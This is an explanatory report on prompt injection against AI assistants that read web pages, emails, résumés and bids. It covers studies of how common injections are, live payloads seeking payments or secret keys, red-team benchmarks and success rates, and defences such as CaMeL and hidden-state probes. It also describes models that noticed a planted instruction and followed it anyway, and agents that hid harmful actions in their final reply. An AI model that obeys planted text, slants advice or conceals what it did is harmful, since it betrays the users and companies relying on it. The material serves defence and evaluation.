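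**Visible praise** is ordinary marketing on either view. A buyer can discount a brochure's claim that its product is the best on the market, but a model may not. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that claims of authority, such as a famous affiliation, made every tested model worse at judging academic papers. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and altered one of the four about a little-known brand. The table shows how often the models ranked that brand's earbuds first or second in their recommendations.

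| Model | Original documents | Visible persuasion added | Planted instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% |

The visible persuasion included an emotional story and a false claim to be ranked first. It had a large effect on Sonnet and Haiku, but the increases for the other two models could be due to chance. Influencing a model can't be enough to count as manipulation, or most good advertising would qualify. The false ranking is deceptive, but it would also deceive a human reader.

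Hidden praise is harder to defend, even when it is true. Hidden text in a report, like RWA.io's, reaches the model but gives the reader no chance to discount it, and a company has no need to hide praise that would persuade an informed reader. A meta description is also absent from the visible page, but it has a known place and purpose, and search engines can show it to people searching.

An instruction to remember isn't always hidden, since a careful visitor can read it in the link or the chat. A fair test is whether the company would put the whole request on the button. Someone who clicks "Summarise this page and save us as a trusted source" has agreed to both actions, but someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" has agreed only to the summary, and the company has used that agreement to get itself saved as a trusted source. The buttons that Microsoft found fail this test, though honest labels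 would fix them.

Planted instructions can be a problem even when readers can see them. Search Engine Journal describes a security blog about prompt injection that ended its list of references with a plainly visible order for AI systems to always recommend a book. The blog was still giving orders to other people's assistants. Wang and colleagues argue that a provider's right to publish content about its product gives it no authority over the user's agent. That seems right. The blog can recommend the book to its readers, and an assistant can report that the blog recommends it.

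Companies also have a selfish reason not to plant instructions. In Paeng's test, the planted instruction helped the brand with GPT-4o-mini but badly hurt it with Sonnet and Opus. When Paeng combined the instruction with the persuasive text, Opus recommended the brand in none of 50 runs, even though the brand's other three documents were unchanged. When he removed the altered document, the brand still appeared in 28% of runs. Paeng attributes the penalty to safety training, but comparing finished products can't isolate the cause.

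If a model penalises a whole brand for one planted instruction, a competitor could exploit this by planting clumsy praise in a review of the brand's product. The model could also penalise a company for text that an outside editor added without the company's knowledge, as may have happened to RWA.io.

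## How often attacks occur and how often they succeed

Microsoft counted the companies that put memory prompts behind their buttons, but did not count how many assistants followed them. Most evidence on prompt injection has a similar gap. Studies that count planted text rarely record how models responded to it, and success rates mostly come from tests in which researchers write the attacks. A company needs both the frequency and the success rate to estimate its risk, but it can't simply multiply them, because people who plant text on real websites and files seem to be much less skilled than professional testers.

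### Planted instructions on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles that only quoted such phrases. Two reviewers checked the matches, partly by grouping near-identical cases, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

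That is about 8 pages per million. Injections appeared on 285 hosts, or one in 87,000. The host figure is often more informative, because site operators planted about 80% of the injections, and an operator can add the same text to thousands of pages at once.

To study the injections' aims, the researchers added 3,312 cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found these cases by searching for the phrases, so the cases don't help estimate how common injections are. An injection with several aims counts more than once in the table.

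| What the text tries to do | Injections | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it output random numbers | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Make an AI system reveal that it is one | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Improve a reputation, through promotion, citations or good reviews | 1,521 | 10% |
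| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

Website owners wrote most of these injections to annoy or repel programs that copy their pages. The attempts to improve a reputation are closest to the attacks on office tools, and 48 of them promoted job candidates. About half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. A tool that reads only the page's text would never receive those injections.

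The same group's summarising tests used injections that people had really planted, which is unusual. Models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The two closed-source models, whose makers don't release them for download, followed the injected text in 5 of 800 runs and pointed it out in about a quarter of the runs.

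Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, using Gemini and then human reviewers to sort the matches. It found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, with little sign of the advanced methods published by researchers. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be a few pages or many.

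### Ten live examples from Forcepoint

Forcepoint has published individual cases instead of a rate. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live websites. Two tried to get money from AI agents, one through a $5,000 PayPal payment and the other through a donation link. Others asked the AI to provide a secret access key, delete what looks like a backup folder, or visit a site's administration page. Most of the rest tried to promote a site or its author, or to make the AI refuse to answer.

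Sewani reports no agent that paid, deleted or revealed anything, and no victim, so his examples don't support his conclusion that every case ends in a real action. Some do support his other conclusion, that attackers are actively using prompt injection as a weapon, but others look like jokes. One page contained an instruction to write a poem about corn, another to repeat the word "cows", and a third had the label "AI funnies" in its code. The $5,000 request is harder to explain as a prank, but nobody has shown that an agent with access to a PayPal account ever read it.

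Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a case closer to office use, in which someone planted text to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The attacker only needed the model to approve the advertisement, not to make a payment or reveal data.

### A court filing with no AI to read it

A Connecticut judge sanctioned a self-represented litigant for hiding instructions in a court filing. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the man used nearly invisible text in a July 2026 motion to tell any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it. Someone at the court noticed odd white space on the page. The man hid more text in later filings, including jokes and a link to a SpongeBob clip, and described the original instruction as an audit of the court's systems. On 6 August the judge took away his right to file electronically.

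The instruction couldn't have worked, because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that the judge read a printed copy and denied the motion. 404 Media later gave the motion to ChatGPT, which also ruled against it and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This was a single run, with no comparison to a copy without the hidden text, and a model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable evidence of what influenced it.

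The Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for a similar trick did use AI. Its system, Galileu, flagged the planted text before the model processed the petition, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. Both cases count as real attempts, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model would have followed the planted instructions.

Real attempts also appear in academic papers. Search Engine Journal reports that in July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden text in unpublished papers by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. The text was meant to get positive reviews from AI reviewers.

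### What web counts can tell a company about its own files

Neither web search shows how common prompt injection is in a company's inbox or shared folders. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, so it contains no private files. The motives also differ, since a website owner may only want to keep AI systems away, whereas someone who sends a company an application or an offer wants a particular decision.

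Attacks seem to be much more common when people have a motive. About 700 in every million hireEZ résumés were flagged and contained hidden instructions, nearly 90 times the rate for web pages. This comparison is rough, because the résumé study looked for hidden text and the web study looked for known phrases, visible or not. But a company that applied the web rate to its job applications would probably greatly underestimate how many contain hidden instructions.

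The web study also counts only instruction injection. Its phrase list would miss false certificates, made-up customer reviews, and instructions in unfamiliar wording or in most languages other than English. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

A company can estimate how often it receives files with injected prompts by scanning a random sample of incoming files and checking the matches by hand. If it finds none in n files, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After a clean sample of 3,000 files, for example, the rate could still be one in every thousand. It could also be higher, because the scan doesn't count injections that the scanner can't recognise.

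### How a red-team test works

In a red-team test, researchers play the attacker. They give an AI system a legitimate task, plant text in something it has to read, decide in advance what counts as success, and allow a set number of attempts.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, simulates settings that include a bank and an office with email, a calendar and files. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The testers can add text to that file that tries to make the agent send money to an attacker. When the agent has finished, a program checks the simulated account and counts the attack as successful if the attacker received the money. The program also checks whether the agent paid the bill, because an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect security score.

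The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. The best agents of 2024 completed fewer than two thirds of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks against them succeeded less than 25% of the time. Adding a separate attack detector cut the success rate to 8%. These results are now out of date. Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

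A success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and compared it with human testers on the same indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red found one in 84%, so the human tests alone would have greatly understated the model's vulnerability.

Public competitions get around this partly by attracting many attackers with different ideas, as Microsoft's email contest did. A later competition covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Its organisers checked whether an attack caused a harmful action and whether the agent's final reply concealed it. Concealment matters for office tools because the user usually sees only the final reply.

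### The rates that AI companies publish

AI companies now include prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by use, number of attempts and safeguards (extra protections around the model, such as filters). Anthropic also publishes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws.

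In the table, "not stated" means that the published account of the result doesn't give the safeguard setting.

| Model | Test | Safeguards | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, operating a graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
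| | | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| | | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, coding, with Gray Swan's attack tool | Off | 1 | 7.03% |
| | | On | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | Not stated | 1 | 0.5% |
| | | | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | Not stated | 1 | 0.2% |
| | | | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | Not stated | 15 | 16.5% |
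| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | Not stated | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Not stated | Average per attack | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Not stated | Average per attack | 0.21% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates of up to 92% for rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. VentureBeat reported the coding results for Opus 4.8. The later Gray Swan results appear in the Opus 5 system card, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes. Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own models did best, but an outside company's benchmark is still better evidence than a developer's own test.

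Newer models do better than older ones within the same test. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. Comparisons between tests are much less useful. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time in one test and 7.03% in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack and the newer Opus 4.8 did not, but this more likely reflects a stronger attacker than a weaker model.

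The improvement OpenAI reports for Astra may be smaller against attackers that use other methods, because OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red for this test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages for the earlier models aren't the probability of a breach in a real product.

Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/n rule, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result is very good, but calling the problem solved would require more evidence.

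### Why a rate of 0.5% can still matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200). Even at Astra's rate of 0.21%, the chance is 34%. An attacker can make 200 attempts with little effort by sending emails, and each search that retrieves a planted file from a shared folder is another attempt.

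Real attempts aren't independent, however. The table below shows how much this matters by comparing the formula's predictions with testers' published results.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
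| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rate is always lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If an attack always works in 5 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 95, one attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average, and 200 attempts per scenario still succeed in only 5% of scenarios. The formula would predict nearly 100%, because it uses the same success rate for every scenario.

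Sending the same email 200 times has a similar problem. If a filter recognises the first copy, it will probably recognise the rest.

But the formula's answer can also be too low, because attackers learn from failure, as the teams in Microsoft's contest did. Their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first.

If an attacker doesn't care which company falls for the attack and sends each of 200 companies one email with a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 200 × 0.005 = 1. This average is the same whether or not the results are independent. Independence affects only how the successes are spread. If all 200 companies use the same assistant with the same weakness, most emails will fail everywhere and an occasional one will work at many companies at once.

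### The missing tests of slanted advice

Nearly all these tests measure whether the AI system does something it should never do. AgentDojo can check whether money moved, and the judges of the email contest could check whether the assistant sent the required message. A program can score thousands of such attempts without human judgement.

A summary that makes a supplier sound slightly better than it should is much harder to score, because the assistant was supposed to write a summary and a reasonable person might have written the same one. A score of 0.2% on a test of unauthorised actions therefore doesn't mean that planted text changes only 0.2% of recommendations. Hu and Zhao's false analyst ratings changed GPT-4's rating in at least 38% of reports. GPT-4 is an old model, but the gap between 0.2% and 38% is big enough that a company shouldn't use one kind of result to estimate the other.

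There is also a gap in the research on delayed effects. Chu surveyed 116 papers on the security of AI agents and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as a memory planted in an agent in April that affects a shortlist in July.

A company could test whether planted text slants the advice of a tool that compares bids. It would take a set of old tenders and make two copies of one bid in each, identical except that one contains the planted text. A third copy, with harmless text of the same length in the same place, would show whether extra text alone changes the result. Gibney's invoice test also compared a clean and an altered version, but of only one email.

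The company would then run the tool several times on each copy. It would still need a good range of tenders, because fifty runs on one tender give a precise answer about that tender but very little information about others.

The main result should be the change in the decision:

change = share of comparisons the bidder wins with the altered copy − share it wins with the clean copy

Measuring the decision avoids arguments about tone, since a summary may call a bidder "excellent" instead of "good" without changing who gets the contract. If a person makes the final choice, the test should give the summaries to experienced buyers who don't know which version they have, and record whom they pick. Someone should also list the facts a fair summary must include, such as a penalty clause, before the test starts, so that the test also counts omissions.

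Small changes take a lot of data to detect. Suppose a bidder wins 25% of comparisons with the clean copy. The company would need about 330 independent comparisons for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise to 30%, it would need about 1,250 for each version.

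## Technical defences and human checking

Suppose a company invites bids for cleaning its offices, and a buyer uses an AI assistant to compare the twelve proposals. One PDF contains a hidden instruction to rank its bidder first and leave the cancellation fee out of the summary. Its appendix contains a visible instruction to email the rival bids to an outside address. The price on the front page is £96,000 a year, but the price schedule further back adds up to £118,000. The front page also lists 15 years of experience, but the firm has four.

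Most defences against prompt injection can help against the two orders but not the two lies. Microsoft sorts defences into probabilistic ones, which lower an attack's chance of success, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even if the model misbehaves. Defences applied as the model reads the proposal are mostly probabilistic, and the deterministic ones limit what the assistant can do afterwards.

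### Passing on only what a person can see

A company can remove hidden text before the model receives the proposal. Either a program deletes text that breaks a set of visibility rules, or a model reads an image of each page instead of the extracted text. The image check that the hireEZ researchers ran on résumés cost 1.3 cents per file. At that rate, checking twelve bids would cost about 16 cents, and checking a million emails would cost about $13,000.

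A strict filter would also delete legitimate content that doesn't show on the page, such as speaker notes and image descriptions for blind readers.

In the cleaning proposal, this defence removes the hidden instruction, so the cancellation fee has a fair chance of appearing in the summary. It leaves the emailing request, the price and the claimed experience, because a person can see them.

### Marking outside text as untrusted

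Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, shows the model which text came from outside. It has three modes. Delimiting puts a randomised marker before and after the text, so an attacker can't easily guess it and fake the end of the document. Datamarking puts a special character between the words, so every sentence is marked as external, even in the middle of a long file. Encoding converts the text into a standard code that the model can read but that doesn't look like an ordinary request. In each mode, the developer's instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the outside text.

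Spotlighting is easy to add because it needs no new model, but its modes differ in how much they protect and how much they disrupt the task. A model that has to decode a proposal before summarising it has more chances to make mistakes. Sandwich prompting, a simpler related technique, repeats the user's request after the document. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that both techniques protected much less well on the AgentDojo benchmark than CaMeL, a design that keeps outside text away from the model that plans.

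A marker can't force the model to do anything. Ye and colleagues found that a model also infers where text came from by its style, so a request that reads like the buyer's own may still work. Markers also don't protect against the false price, because the buyer wants the assistant to use the price in the marked text.

### Detectors

A detector scans for injected instructions before they can affect the answer. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. The application then has to handle any document it flags. If the document is a proposal for a cleaning contract, blocking it would exclude the bidder from the tender, possibly over a line that a hired editor added. Some newer filters try to delete only the injected instructions.

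A detector can examine the model's internal activity as it reads, rather than the text itself. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on eight open-weight models to detect whether the latest material an agent had received contained an injection. The strictest test used kinds of task, attack and developer instruction that were not in the probes' training data.

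The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with an injection than to one without. Guessing would give 0.5, and the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979. Some of the same models still followed the injections, so a model can encode the presence of an injection and still act on it. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap.

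They tried to close this gap by starting the model's reasoning with a short warning whenever the probe's score was high. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for one small model and from 34.6% to zero for a larger one. A company can't look inside a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, but a small open model might read the same material and detect attacks. One such model's probe did about as well on other models' tasks as their own probes.

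A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms in an office if injections are rarer there than in the test. In the strictest test, about a quarter of the cases for one of the models contained an injection. Only about 7 in 10,000 of the hireEZ résumés contained instructions to the model. A hypothetical detector that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of clean files would produce about 100 false alarms for every seven correct ones.

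Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%. This is true of attackers who can keep trying, such as anyone who can send email. A cleaning firm that submits one bid a year has much less chance to search. But even a very good instruction detector would not flag a false price in that bid, because a false price is not an instruction.

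### Training models to rank instructions by source

AI companies train their models to rank instructions by source. In several published methods, each training example has one slot for the user's instruction and another for data. According to Wen and colleagues, the model learns from these examples to follow only the instruction in the first slot, even when the data contains a command.

Wen and colleagues also warn that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at following instructions. But in recent figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies' newer models resisted more attacks than their older ones on the same tests. Both can be true if training against injections has improved faster than the underlying weakness has grown.

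Using a better-trained model takes almost no effort from the customer, but it leaves the customer dependent on the vendor. Most companies use closed models that they can't retrain, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. For the cleaning proposal, a well-trained model would probably ignore both orders. But this training only teaches a model whose orders to follow, so it doesn't help the model tell whether a supplier is lying about its price.

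Defences that rely on a model's learned behaviour have often done well on fixed tests but much worse against attackers who adapted to them. For this reason, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) don't treat them as guarantees in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. The probes are a partial exception because they still recognised injections in two adaptive tests. But the probes' own designers ran those tests, and outside attackers may do better.

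### Limiting permissions

An assistant that only compares bids doesn't need to send email. Without a mail tool, it can't carry out the request in the appendix, however persuasive the request is. Microsoft recommends the same approach for files, where an organisation can label sensitive documents and stop Copilot from summarising them. An injection then can't extract their contents through Copilot, provided the software enforces the labels.

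Someone has to apply those labels and keep them accurate. The assistant also can no longer answer legitimate questions about the blocked files. Permissions help less when the task needs a dangerous tool. If the buyer wants the assistant to email the comparison to a manager, the company can't simply take away its mail tool.

### Six ways to separate reading from acting

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They assume that someone will eventually fool the model, so they propose six ways to arrange the software so that an attacker who does so achieves little.

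The table applies their patterns to the buyer's request to compare the bids and email the result to a manager.

| Pattern | How it would work | What text in a bid could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a few ready-made commands, such as "list bids by price", and never sees the results | Put a false price in the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its steps before it opens any bid | Change the contents of the email, but not add another email |
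| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each bid and returns only numbers or yes/no answers, and a later step combines them | Change the answers about its own bid |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing the bids, while another reads them and has no tools | Change what the reading model reports |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes the whole task as a program before any bid is opened | Change the values that the program handles |
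| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's wording once the model has turned it into a command | Much the same as before, since this pattern mainly guards against injections in the user's own prompt |

The action-selector gives the strongest protection but makes the assistant least useful. The assistant could list the bids, but it couldn't explain how they differ. Plan-then-execute suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as "read today's calendar and send it to my boss". It fails when the next step depends on what a document contains.

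Map-reduce fits bid comparison well. A planted order to downgrade a competitor can't work, because the model that reads the order is never given the competitor's bid. The restriction on answers is just as important, because a reading model that could return free text might pass the planted order on to the next model.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is a working implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. Willison explains that it fixes a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Under the dual LLM pattern, the planning model never sees the notes, so nobody can use them to add a step to the plan. But text planted in the notes can make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the assistant will then send the document there.

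In CaMeL, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For this request, the program would get Bob's address and the document's name from the notes, then fetch the document and send it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line.

When a line needs information from the notes, the interpreter calls the reading model, which has no tools and must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the value without showing it to the planning model, and tags it with "capabilities" that record where it came from and who may see it.

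Tags carry over to anything computed from the value. In the notation Kolluri and colleagues use for this family of defences, a value z made from x and y has the label

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ picks the more restrictive of the two labels. If either x or y is untrusted, so is z.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. One policy might allow email to a trusted address and require the user's approval for any other. The attacker can still replace Bob's address in the notes, but the new address is tagged as coming from the notes, so the interpreter stops and asks the user for approval, even if no model has noticed the attack.

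### What the separation costs

CaMeL completes fewer legitimate tasks than an unprotected agent, though estimates of the loss vary widely. Tallam and Miller report that it completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. That figure needs confirmation because they work for a security company and cite the wrong paper for it. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from deterministic defences at up to 30% on the same benchmark.

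*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger loss. In its test, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and had an interest in the result, so this may understate what CaMeL can do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

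Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Researchers score the protected agent on what it completes without any human approval. They score the unprotected agent as if a person had approved everything, although many real agents have to ask before consequential actions. A fairer measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) / (all tasks)

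The usual tests compare a protected agent that can never ask a person for help (k = 0) with an unprotected one that can ask without limit (unlimited k). Some of the tasks CaMeL fails in these tests are therefore ones it could finish if it were allowed to ask.

Someone also has to write and update a policy for every tool, which worries Willison because even security specialists struggle with such rules. Using two models adds time and expense, although the reading model can be small and cheap.

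### Successors in 2026

Several designs try to reduce these drawbacks or close gaps in CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the entire program before any of it runs, whereas CaMeL might read fifty documents before detecting that the last step breaks a policy. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and tests each one against the policies. If a path fails, the planning model gets a description of the problem and can try again.

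One of their example rules forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. For invoices, this would amount to a familiar accounting control, where the agent could pay only the amount in the company's own order, to an account in the company's records.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tags can miss information that leaks when the program skips a step. They built an agent on a small programming language whose security properties have a computer-checked formal proof. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs.

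Peters-Gill and colleagues studied several CaMeL agents working together. Text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as part of its instructions, so a group of individually protected agents may still be vulnerable. Their version of CaMeL sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the new version. The new version completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

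A looser design than CaMeL may protect an agent with almost no loss of usefulness. In AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, the main agent sends helpers to read outside material and accepts only fields in a fixed format from them. Unlike CaMeL, it can still change its plan as it learns more. With AgentSys, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence. This flexibility means AgentSys can't guarantee that outside text won't influence the plan.

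### A false price in a fixed field

Although all these designs can stop planted text from triggering an action, none can stop a document from misleading a model that has to judge it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the separation to agents that operate a computer, acknowledges that the separation doesn't necessarily protect the data flowing through a valid plan.

For the cleaning proposal, suppose the reading model fills in two fields for each bid, price and years of experience. The instructions to rank the bidder first and to email the rival bids are dropped because neither field can hold them. However, the false price of £96,000 and the claimed 15 years of experience are still entered.

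An ordinary program then scores each bid out of 100:

score = 60 × (lowest price / this price) + 2 × (years of experience, up to 20)

The best honest rival charges £104,000 and has 12 years of experience. The other ten bids cost more and score lower.

| Information in the dishonest bid | Dishonest bidder's score | Best rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| True price and experience | 60.9 | 84.0 |
| Only the price is false | 68.0 | 79.4 |
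| Only the experience is false | 82.9 | 84.0 |
| Both are false | 90.0 | 79.4 |

The bidder wins by telling both lies, without giving the model any instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their résumé-screening example, where an applicant can still trick the model that reads the résumé into reporting too many years of experience. They add that an applicant could also score highly by sending a particularly good-looking résumé.

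The false price also lowers the honest rival's score by 4.6 points, because the formula compares every bid with the lowest price. Map-reduce keeps one bid's text away from the others, but a relative score still lets its numbers affect their scores. Scoring each price against the company's own estimate would avoid this.

The lie about price is easy to catch without a language model. A program can add up the price schedule, or the company can make bidders enter a binding total in a form. The experience claim needs evidence from outside the proposal, such as a company register or a former client. CaMeL's tags would help the buyer see which claims come only from the supplier, but a policy that blocked all such claims would reject every bid, so a person has to decide.

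### What an approval can catch

Many systems require a person to confirm consequential actions. Outlook's Copilot can draft a message, for example, but the user has to send it. Confirmation works well when the action itself looks wrong. A buyer who sees a request to email eleven confidential bids to an unknown address will probably refuse.

Approval works badly when the action is right but the reason for it is wrong. After the false comparison, the assistant might ask, "Send the award letter to this bidder?" The buyer requested an award letter, the address is correct, and the bidder is ranked first, but the buyer can't tell from the question that the ranking is based on two lies.

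People also tire of approving requests. Willison describes users who see so many that they say yes to everything, and notes that even an experienced security researcher fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the interface matters, since a draft is much harder to check by ear than on a screen. The three Baltimore employees who approved a fraudster's bank details show that adding approvers isn't enough if nobody phones to verify the details.

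One response is to ask the user for approval less often. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that takes security policies into account when planning its actions. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier Microsoft design. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each resulting action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten.

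That saves nine interruptions, but a person endorsing an email has to spot one planted task among nine real ones, whereas a person approving a single action sees exactly what will happen. Even a careful reader would miss text hidden from view. Endorsement therefore seems best for short documents that the user can see in full.

The study counted approval requests and assumed that a person would grant those needed for successful tasks, so it measured how often the agent interrupts people but did not test how well they judge the requests. A company could test its own reviewers by planting harmless, known errors in some of their AI summaries, telling staff that this will happen but not when, and correcting each error before anyone acts on it. The test needs a large sample, because if reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

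Such a test should count wrong statements and omissions separately, because a single average could hide that reviewers catch most false figures but almost no omissions.

### Why an omission is invisible

A cleaning proposal might contain a cancellation fee and a hidden instruction to leave the fee out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, its summary will be the same as for an otherwise identical proposal with no fee or hidden instruction.

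A reviewer who sees only that summary has no information with which to distinguish the two proposals. Experience, care and training help only if they make the reviewer suspicious enough to open the original.

A required checklist makes some omissions visible. If every summary must have a line for cancellation fees, the assistant has to fill it in, leave it blank or write "none". A reader can ask about a blank or check a "none" against the original document. But the checklist covers only the subjects its author thought of, so the summary can still omit an unusual clause.

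### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how four common checks would deal with the cleaning proposal if the hidden order had succeeded.

| Check | False price | Missing cancellation fee |
|---|---|---|
| Links from the summary to source passages | Misses it if the link leads to the front page, which gives the same false price | Misses it, because there is no sentence to link |
| Reading the original | Finds it if the reader adds up the price schedule | Finds it |
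| A second run without the suspect proposal | Misses it | Misses it |
| A record of what the model read | Lets an investigator find it later | Shows whether the fee reached the model |

None of these checks would expose the false claim of 15 years' experience, because the original proposal contains the same claim.

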